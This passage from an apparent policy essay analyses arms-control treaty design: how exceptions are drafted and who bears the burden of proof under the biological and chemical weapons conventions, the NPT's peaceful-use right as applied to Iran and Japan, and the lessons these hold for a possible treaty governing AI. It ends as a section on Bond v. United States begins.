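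### Drafting rules and their costs

An open-ended exception is safest where the permitted work looks different from the forbidden work, as making plastics does from gassing a town. Where the two look alike, a closed list of permitted purposes makes it harder for a government to relabel forbidden work as permitted. But until enough states agree to change it, a closed list also blocks useful work that nobody foresaw.

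If an exception permits the harmful act itself, the drafters need to define how, where and to whom it may be done. Keeping "domestic" in front of "law enforcement" would have ruled out police operations abroad, but it would not have prevented the use of gas in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. A rule that police may use only chemicals whose effects wear off quickly would have excluded that gas, but it would also have left the Russian authorities to choose between negotiating and storming a booby-trapped theatre without it. Insisting on either rule in 1992 might have made the negotiators miss their deadline.

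The biodefence dispute is a reason to allow no exceptions for hardware designed to cause harm, in national law as well as in the treaty. Under such a rule, defenders couldn't test a real bomblet and would have to rely on computer models and intelligence reports, which may be wrong.

Anyone who uses an exception should have to declare it. After the Moscow siege, the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) proposed that states tell the OPCW in advance which chemicals they hold for law enforcement, because secrecy causes suspicion. Tucker wanted the United States to list all its biodefence projects, including classified ones, without technical details. The United States had left all three of its secret projects out of its annual declarations under the biological treaty. Openness carries risks in both fields. Hostage-takers who know which chemicals the police hold can bring an antidote, and a list of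 biodefence projects may show where a country feels vulnerable.

Someone other than the user should decide whether the work qualifies. In 2004 each American agency was responsible for policing its own biodefence research, and Tucker feared that agencies would press their lawyers to find loopholes. Tucker proposed a review board drawn from several departments, and would have allowed tests on an engineered pathogen only if another country had already made it and the president had approved. That would prevent a government from inventing threats in order to study them, but its researchers could start work on a new germ only after an enemy had it. (An AI developer that builds attacks with its own models to learn how to stop them faces the same choice.)

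The drafters also have to decide who may narrow an exception later. If they require consensus, a state can veto any limit on its own conduct, as Russia could have done in 2021. If they allow a majority vote, governments may refuse to join for fear of being bound later by terms they did not accept when they signed.

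## Who has to prove what the work is for

Governments can agree on every permitted purpose and still disagree about whether a particular laboratory is pursuing one. If the evidence is weak on both sides, the result depends on which government has to prove its case and how sure the judges have to be. The biological and chemical weapons treaties leave much of this open, which is one reason a 2022 dispute over laboratories in Ukraine ended without a finding.

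### Evidence, persuasion and the standard of proof

Suppose a furniture shop sues a customer over an unpaid bill for a sofa. The shop must produce evidence of the sale, such as an order form. If it has none, the judge can dismiss the claim without asking the customer anything.

The duty to persuade, which is what lawyers usually mean by the burden of proof, determines who loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing everyone. In English law, a shop suing a customer for the price of a sofa has to persuade the judge that the customer bought it. But a customer who admits buying it and claims to have paid has to prove the payment, and loses if nobody can find a receipt or a bank record.

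The standard of proof is how sure a court has to be. In a civil case, the judge only has to think one account more likely than the other, whereas a criminal court has to be sure of guilt.

Arms treaties rarely set a standard of proof, so investigators tend to adopt their own. In 2020 an OPCW team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. That standard is well below what a criminal court would require. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The team had to establish what happened and who did it, but it didn't have to judge anyone's purpose, because a chemical attack on a town has no peaceful purpose.

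### Two readings of "no justification"

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. Suppose a public health laboratory has 300 vials of plague bacteria and nobody can establish what they are for. Its government would be in breach of the treaty if it had to justify the vials, but not if its accuser had to show that no justification exists.

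The word "justification" supports putting the burden of proof on the holder, because people normally expect a justification from whoever did the thing in question. The absence of the word "intended" also supports this reading. And an accuser who bore the burden would have to rule out every peaceful use, including any recorded only in the laboratory's own files.

The wording of the biological treaty favours putting the burden of proof on the accuser. Article I refers to agents that "have no justification", and an agent can have a justification that nobody has explained yet. The lack of justification is also part of the definition of what the treaty bans, so an accuser has to prove it, just as a shop suing over an unpaid bill has to prove the sale. The chemical treaty instead treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for" permitted purposes. A government that relies on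 this exception is more like a customer who claims to have paid the bill and has to prove it.

Two later articles of the biological treaty also support putting the burden of proof on the accuser. Under Article VI, a complaint to the Security Council should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". Article X gives members a right to exchange biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, which would be of little use if a government had to prove that every culture it received was for peaceful use.

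Putting the burden on the accuser is the better reading, but it doesn't allow the holder to stay silent. Evidence of a tonne of anthrax spores in a warehouse is enough to require an answer, and the holder has the records that might supply one. If the holder offers no explanation, other governments can reasonably conclude that there isn't one. The members have accepted a mild version of this duty. According to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023), they have repeatedly agreed that a state accused of a breach should give a specific and timely response. They have not agreed on how convincing the response has to be.

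### Consultation and complaint under the biological treaty

No court or inspectorate exists to apply either reading. Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, and a member that remains dissatisfied can call a formal consultative meeting. As Zanders recounts, the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat wrote in 1972 that friendly countries don't need such consultations and countries at war won't cooperate in them. A formal meeting can reach a conclusion only by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block it.

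Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997. The previous December its authorities had found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. They blamed an American anti-narcotics aircraft that had crossed the island on an authorised flight in October and, according to Cuba, released a cloud of smoke. The United States called the accusation deliberate disinformation. Twelve states sent observations after the meeting, and Bijl and colleagues note that Denmark and the Netherlands did not think the treaty covered insects.

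Cuba asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed. In December 1997 the British chairman reported that the subject's technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible. Zanders points out that the Americans could have sought an independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from. But even a clear result would have settled the matter only if both governments accepted it.

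Under Article VI, a member that "finds" another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which "may" then investigate. Zanders notes that, under this wording, the complainant is supposed to be certain before anyone has investigated, while the Council is free to do nothing. The members have never specified what sort of evidence a complaint needs. The Council's five permanent members can also veto any substantive decision, including one to investigate themselves.

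### Challenge inspection under the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty has stronger procedures. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that receives a request for clarification has ten days to supply information "sufficient to answer the doubt" and explain how that information answers it. The government that asked can also request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory.

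The requesting government has to supply the information behind its concern and must not make unfounded requests. This is a light duty, because the inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. At least 31 of the Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, have to vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

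The inspected government then has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It has to produce evidence but doesn't have to persuade anyone, so a government that opens its stores and hands over its purchase records has made the effort, even if some doubt remains. It may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but if it offers an alternative to full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree on one with the inspectors. A government that simply refuses has broken Article IX, whether or not it owns any chemical weapons, and inspectors can establish the breach without knowing anybody's purpose.

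The inspectors report the facts and how far the government cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether a breach has occurred. Trapp (2019), who was a technical adviser in the negotiations, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this procedure is less clear than it sounds. He recalls that some negotiators wanted each government to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to judge compliance. It can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so an accused government can't block a finding on its own, although it can at a meeting under the biological treaty. But Article IX sets no standard of proof.

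In the treaty's first 24 years no member requested a challenge inspection, and none is known to have done so since. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but had never requested an inspection. In April 2018, a week after the chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

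The likely reasons for this reluctance are practical. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can cite their report for years, and the Council can consider whether the accuser abused its right and should pay towards the cost. The treaty doesn't let OPCW staff start an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) reminded the Council. They can only prepare for a request, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that they were still preparing 28 years after the treaty took effect.

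### The dispute over laboratories in Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian officials claimed to have found evidence that Ukraine was urgently removing traces of a military biological programme financed by the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had indeed funded Ukrainian laboratories. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons sites and find peaceful work for weapons scientists, and in 2005 it signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry on keeping dangerous microbes from people who might misuse them. Ukrainian laboratories had also destroyed microbes after the invasion, but Zanders reports that the World Health Organization had advised this in case an attack or untrained soldiers released them. He adds that many documents Russia presented as captured secrets had been on public websites for years.

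Russia had taken its accusations to the Security Council three times by mid-May. On 13 June it sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this reply and on 29 June called for a formal consultative meeting, the second in the treaty's history.

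The meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. It took place in private, with 89 member states and Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia relied on four things:

- a patent issued in the United States that it said could have uses in biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine
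- a Turkish Bayraktar drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- the Pentagon's funding of the laboratories

None of this showed a breach. A patent shows that somebody had an idea, not that anybody built the device. The complaint about the microbes did address the treaty's test of types, but laboratories also keep samples of rare diseases so they can recognise an outbreak. The drone was potentially more serious, since Article I separately bans equipment designed for hostile use of germs, but the size of a spray tank doesn't show what anyone designed it to spray. And the Pentagon had a peaceful reason to pay for laboratory security, which was to stop others from acquiring the microbes.

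The United States and Ukraine replied with statements and technical presentations. The Americans argued that much of their help was peaceful cooperation of the kind Article X encourages. Zanders writes that Russia kept raising new issues while the other two were answering the ones it had already given notice of. On the first day of the September session, the Russian delegation was already seeking co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome.

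Lentzos counted 42 states that rejected the allegations. Eight, including China, said the United States and Ukraine still had questions to answer, but none joined Russia in alleging a breach. Another 12 took neither side and 25 expressed no public view. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records only that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia argued in its letter of 24 October that Ukraine and the United States had not provided the "necessary explanations" to fully allay its concerns. Russia thus put the burden of proof on the accused. It proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, report by 30 November. Lentzos found that the 310-page dossier submitted with the complaint contained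 the same information Russia had already presented in Geneva.

On 2 November the Council voted on the proposal, which needed nine votes to pass. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten non-permanent members abstained. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), the record of the meeting, includes several abstaining members' explanations of what was missing. Mexico wanted "credible evidence", Norway "probable cause" and Ghana "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to win if unanswered. These standards differ, but all three put the duty to produce evidence on Russia. China's delegate took the opposite view, that an investigation was reasonable because Russia's questions had not been "fully answered".

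Russia had not met any of these standards. Norway's delegate thought the documents suggested a legitimate peaceful purpose. But even an honest accuser with a better case would have had trouble proving it. The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russian troops had occupied some of the laboratories, so investigators could not have been sure that nobody had tampered with the evidence there.

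The United States and Ukraine couldn't clear themselves either. They could explain every document Russia produced but couldn't show that no secret laboratory existed elsewhere. Because the Geneva meeting worked by consensus, Russia could also block any finding in their favour. In August 2023 Russian delegates argued that their questions were still pending because the meeting had reached no consensus, and that a member could restart the procedure as often as it liked.

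### Iraq and the problem of proving a negative

The Security Council can assign the burden of proof itself, as it did for Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors would then destroy or remove. The Council would not lift its embargo on Iraqi exports until it agreed that Iraq had complied. In practice, Iraq had to show that it had no such weapons left, and the inspectors had no burden to prove otherwise. The inspectors' commission, UNSCOM, worked outside the biological weapons treaty, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, and the reversed burden came from the terms imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

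Putting the burden of proof on Iraq worked at first. Iraq denied ever making biological weapons, but the inspectors discovered that in the late 1980s it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed only a small fraction of that, and officials could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The inspectors had applied a types-and-quantities test to an ingredient, and Iraq's failure to explain the missing tonnes counted against it because the burden was on Iraq.

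But Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without telling the inspectors, and had kept poor records. When it later disclosed this, it couldn't prove it, and after four years of lies about the biological programme few governments would take its word. In November 2002 the Council gave it a last chance to make a full declaration, and it handed over some 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors by then, told the Council in February 2003 that many banned items were still unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that they existed but said he couldn't rule it out. An American-led coalition invaded the following month. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons years earlier.

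A negative is easy to prove if it is narrow enough. A waterworks manager can show that a shed contains no chlorine by opening the door. Iraq had to show that there was no anthrax anywhere in a country of more than 400,000 square kilometres, and each empty building was evidence only about that building. (A developer told to prove that it had kept no copy of an AI model's weights would have the same difficulty, and weights are much easier to hide.) The question about the growth medium was fairer because it concerned a known quantity that Iraq had bought. A drafter who wants to reverse the burden should therefore tie it to particular purchases or activities that the holder can document.

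### Scoring safeguards instead of proving intent

The INTENT proposal of 2025 asks laboratories for evidence of this narrower kind. Bijl and colleagues would have auditors score each laboratory from 1 to 4 on four indicators, whose initials give the scheme part of its name:

- technical risk, such as dangerous agents kept without justification or without adequate containment
- executive oversight, including training, a safety committee and supervision by senior scientists
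- negligence, such as missing safety plans or a failure to vet staff
- transparency, which suffers if the laboratory hides its protocols, refuses audits or describes its aims vaguely

The average score places the laboratory in one of four tiers. A Tier 1 laboratory follows international norms. In Tier 2, the work is probably peaceful but safety practices are uneven. Tier 3 covers clear violations of safety norms, as well as concealed or unexplained work. In Tier 4, strong circumstantial evidence suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and this rating could be grounds for a formal investigation.

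A laboratory can meet this burden by producing a safety plan and letting the auditors in, whereas it can't prove that it has no hostile intentions. Governments may also accept a poor grade more readily than an accusation of making weapons.

The weak point is the premise that "intent can be implied by the absence of critical biosafety and biosecurity measures". A laboratory may lack safeguards because it lacks money, and Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that standards and resources differ between countries. A well-run weapons programme, meanwhile, has good reason to vet its staff and protect them from infection. Many modern biosafety methods came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the United States developed biological weapons until 1969. Carelessness and weapons work do sometimes go together, as in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least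 66 people.

Averaging makes the problem worse. A weapons laboratory that poses as a vaccine institute might score 2 for technical risk because its cover story is plausible, 1 for oversight, 1 for negligence and 4 for transparency because it refuses audits. Its average is 2, so the auditors would class it as probably peaceful. A poor hospital laboratory with weak containment, no safety committee and no written plans might score 3 in each of the first three categories and 1 for transparency because it welcomes auditors. Its average of 2.5 is worse, although nothing about the laboratory suggests a weapon.

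Auditors would learn more about purpose from the scheme if they kept the scores separate instead of averaging them. An unexplained stock of a dangerous agent or a refusal to admit auditors is some evidence of a hidden purpose and could by itself prompt a request for an explanation. A refusal is still ambiguous, because companies have trade secrets and governments fear espionage. A missing safety committee is mainly a reason to offer the laboratory help.

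## The right to peaceful nuclear use and the capability it leaves behind

A laboratory that passes every audit keeps its microbes, equipment and trained staff, and could later use them for another purpose. Countries with nuclear programmes are in the same position. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, forbids nearly all of them to make nuclear weapons but promises all of them the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A government that develops nuclear energy under the treaty can end up with a latent capability, the ability, built up through lawful work, to make a banned weapon quickly once it decides to.

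### How Articles II, III and IV fit together

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Article III requires those members to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

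Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and "in conformity with" Articles I and II. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV also gives parties the right to take part in the exchange of nuclear equipment, materials and information.

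Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an object-based ban. A non-nuclear state may not build a nuclear explosive device for any purpose, including excavation. The article covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons because American and Soviet engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and a device that can do this can also be used as a weapon.

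Purpose matters at the earlier stages. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, and Article IV protects the plant only if its purpose is peaceful. But unlike the biological and chemical treaties, the treaty has no types-and-quantities test, so it doesn't limit how much uranium a country may hold or how far the country may enrich it.

### What counts as manufacture

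Assembling a bomb clearly counts as manufacturing one, but lawyers disagree about how much earlier manufacture begins. In July 1968 William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate an answer that lawyers still cite. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009), a report for Congress, includes his remarks as an appendix.

Foster doubted that any general definition could settle every case, but he said that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype explosive, or a component with no other use, would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would not break Article II if the work was under safeguards. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not prove that the work was lawful. Foster thus combined a purpose test with an object test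 for single-purpose items, as Britain's draft disarmament convention had done in 1933.

The international lawyer Daniel Joyner reads "manufacture" more narrowly, as the physical construction of a weapon or its parts. The difference matters for Iran. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives before the end of 2003, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. The purpose of those studies is evidence of a breach under Foster's test, but Iran had not manufactured anything under Joyner's reading.

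Joyner's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "manufacture" and easier to apply, but it would let a country finish every calculation for a bomb before breaking the treaty. Foster's test covers the preparations, but someone has to establish their purpose. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was trying to manufacture nuclear weapons, citing its secrecy, its covert purchasing and the programme's lack of an economic reason. Two years later American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The secrecy and the poor economics were real, but they couldn't show whether Iran still had the same purpose in 2005 as in 2003.

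### Two readings of Article IV

Iran holds that Article IV gives every member a right to enrich uranium. At a committee meeting of the 2026 treaty review conference, Iran's delegate argued that the treaty sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment and rejected any conditions on peaceful use, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. In another statement to the conference, Iran claimed an "inherent right to develop a full national nuclear fuel cycle". A full cycle can include reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, the other main bomb material.

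Britain's delegate told the same committee that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. On this reading, the right to peaceful nuclear use depends on a country obeying Articles I and II, so no country is automatically entitled to the most sensitive technologies. Canada's delegate also said the right depends on full compliance with the treaty.

A stricter version makes the right depend on proven good faith. The UN Security Council came close to this in 2006, when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment after the IAEA's board had reported an "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. But the Council acknowledged Iran's rights under Article IV in a later resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

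Iran is wrong to say that there are no conditions, because the words "in conformity with" are one. Britain suggests that this condition excludes enrichment, but it can't do so by itself, because it applies equally to reactors and medical isotopes. The article also doesn't require a country to prove its good faith first.

Foster's assurance that safeguarded enrichment is lawful doesn't settle the matter either, because the treaty can leave a country free to enrich uranium without obliging another to sell it the equipment.

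In 2010 the broad reading of Article IV had wide support. Sokolski (2010), in *The Untapped Potential of the NPT*, argued for a narrower one but reported that most foreign ministries, including Iran's and America's, insisted on an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. That year's review conference ruled out reinterpreting the article in any way that would limit this right.

There is little official guidance on what "peaceful purposes" means, so *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law-journal article on the phrase, uses American officials' lists of warning signs, such as unmarked nuclear facilities. These signs may justify an inspection, but a government can hide a plant either because it wants a bomb or because it fears an air raid.

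### What inspectors can verify

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and compare the results with the records. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. If everything matches, the IAEA can report that nobody has diverted the declared material from peaceful use.

The IAEA must also look for material that a government has not declared, but its ordinary powers to do so are limited. A country can choose to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

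Weapons work that involves no nuclear material is even harder to investigate. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2005 that the agency had no general mandate to search for "every computer study on weaponization". IAEA members still disagree about how much authority its inspectors have in places where nuclear material may not be present.

Inspections cannot establish what a government will want in five years. Acton (2009) argues in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that the IAEA gives weight to intentions that its investigators do not and cannot assess. Discussions of enforcement then become unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities. Acton would judge a country that breaks the rules by what it has done, whatever its reasons.

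The title of Acton's summary, *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), refers to a 1946 American report. The report concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban on atomic weapons safe while governments ran the dangerous facilities themselves, and proposed that an international authority own those facilities.

A member can also leave the treaty under Article X, on three months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. At the 2026 conference, Japan's delegate said that leaving should not excuse a country that had acquired its nuclear capabilities illicitly. That principle would apply to North Korea, which had broken its safeguards agreement before it withdrew. But a more careful government could acquire the same capabilities lawfully and then give notice without having committed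 a breach.

### How close Iran's uranium was to a bomb

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and assumes, for simplicity, that the plant loses no uranium-235.

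| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms removed | Uranium-238 atoms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 0 | 993 |
| Typical power-reactor fuel | 4.5% | 844 | 149 |
| Some research-reactor fuel | 20% | 965 | 28 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 988 | 5 |
| Typical weapons material | 90% | 992 | 1 |

To make ordinary reactor fuel, a plant removes 844 of the 992 atoms it would remove for a bomb. At 60 per cent enrichment, only about four are left to remove. An entirely peaceful fuel industry therefore does most of the enrichment work for a weapon, and Iran had enriched uranium well beyond the level needed for ordinary reactor fuel.

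The IAEA estimated that in mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60). The IAEA's yardstick for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. By that measure, the stock was enough for ten bombs (265 ÷ 25 = 10.6). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has also said as many as ten.

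The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes the 440.9 kilograms as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. If the figure included the weight of the fluorine, the material would be enough for only about seven bombs. Grossi's estimate is consistent with 440.9 kilograms being the weight of the uranium alone.

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would "probably" need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Building the weapon would take longer. In 2022 a State Department official estimated about a year, and in 2023 the top US general said "several months".

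The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers kept Iran much further from a bomb. It capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, an amount that contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019.

Iran had said that it wanted uranium enriched to 60 per cent to make medical isotopes, but it had no known civilian need for anything close to 440 kilograms. A types-and-quantities test would have required Iran to justify the stock or give it up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such test, and Iran's delegate could correctly reply that no article of the treaty mentions 60 per cent.

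The stock still didn't show that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies publicly assessed in 2025 that it was not building one. Grossi later said that in June 2025 the IAEA had no information indicating a "structured systematic" weapons programme. Iran's leaders may have wanted the uranium as a bargaining chip or as insurance, and they could keep it for those uses without deciding in advance whether to build a weapon.

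### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran had failed to credibly explain uranium particles at two undeclared sites, among other failures to cooperate. The board did not find that Iran was making a weapon, and it did not have to decide what the programme was for, because failing to answer inspectors breaches the agreement whatever the reason.

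Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions. Under the clause, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) dates their return to 27 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no standing to use the clause because they had stopped carrying out their side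 of the deal.

Iran and the IAEA had agreed that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information and access. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not "procure or develop nuclear weapons". On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council.

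In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and the only facility they had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had announced just before the first strikes. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had not checked Iran's for about 17 months.

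Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm this on site. The strikes greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they ended the checks that had shown how much uranium it had.

### Why governments trust Japan

Japan has far more bomb material than Iran. Its government reported about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023, of which some 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the amount in Japan alone is enough for more than a thousand. Japan also has an enrichment plant and builds its own space rockets, but nobody has imposed sanctions on it over these capabilities.

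Japan says it plans to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel, but its reactors have used it slowly, and the stock is now far more than they need in the near term. Japan would also have trouble meeting a strict types-and-quantities test.

Other governments trust Japan largely because of its record. Japan has applied the IAEA's additional protocol since 1999 and publishes its plutonium holdings every year, whereas Iran hid facilities and left inspectors' questions unanswered for years. A Japanese law of 1955 restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and in 1967 the prime minister declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Japan also has less reason to want a bomb because the United States promises to defend it.

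Even so, a 1969 Japanese foreign ministry policy paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. At least some officials therefore saw latent capability as a policy goal. A later government that changed its mind, or lost confidence in American protection, would already have the plutonium.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review. Besides the dispute over enrichment, they argued about controls on nuclear exports. China wanted governments to remove "excessive and unreasonable restrictions". Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful use be justified under the treaty and regularly reviewed by its members, which would have put the burden of proof on the supplier. Canada, Norway and Japan defended export controls, saying they help create the trust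 that nuclear trade depends on.

The conference settled none of this. The last draft had a section on peaceful uses, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed.

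The most visible obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran made much the same promise in its memorandum with the United States the following month, so it probably objected to being the only country named. The 2010 declaration is therefore still the most recent one the members have agreed on, and the next review conference is in 2031.

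### What a right to peaceful AI would leave behind

A treaty that banned hostile uses of AI would probably need a similar promise. A country with few advanced chips and no leading AI company would have little reason to accept inspections if the treaty offered it only restrictions. But each party would keep whatever it had developed under a right to peaceful AI, including trained models, data centres and engineers who know how to adapt the models.

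Some of these models could be turned to hostile use faster than reactor fuel could be made into a bomb. Suppose a health ministry trains a model to find security flaws in hospital software so that its engineers can fix them. An attacker would need to find the same flaws. Iran would have had to enrich its uranium further and then spend months building a weapon, but the ministry might only need to give its model different instructions. Other hostile uses would take longer, since a model that could guide a missile is of little use to a government without missiles.

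Model weights are easy to copy, so inspectors would also have no fixed stock to count, as they do with the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies kept elsewhere.

Iran's Bushehr power plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so Iran gets electricity from it without needing to enrich uranium itself. An AI treaty could likewise make a narrower promise, of access to models running in another country's data centres but not to their weights. A hospital could use such a model to summarise patients' records, and the host could refuse requests that looked like preparations for an attack.

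The host could also read what the hospital sent, or cut off the service during a dispute. Governments that feared this would want their own models, as Iran wants its own enrichment. If they accepted hosted access, the latent capability would stay with the few countries that run the models, and the others would depend on them.

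## Bond v. United States and the reach of domestic criminal law

A treaty binds governments. To apply its duties to the people and companies that make chemicals, grow microbes or train AI models, a government usually has to pass a national law called an implementing statute. The US Congress passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, copying the treaty's purpose test into the criminal code almost word for word. Federal prosecutors later used the statute against a woman who had burned a romantic rival's thumb with chemicals.

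### What changes when the words apply to people

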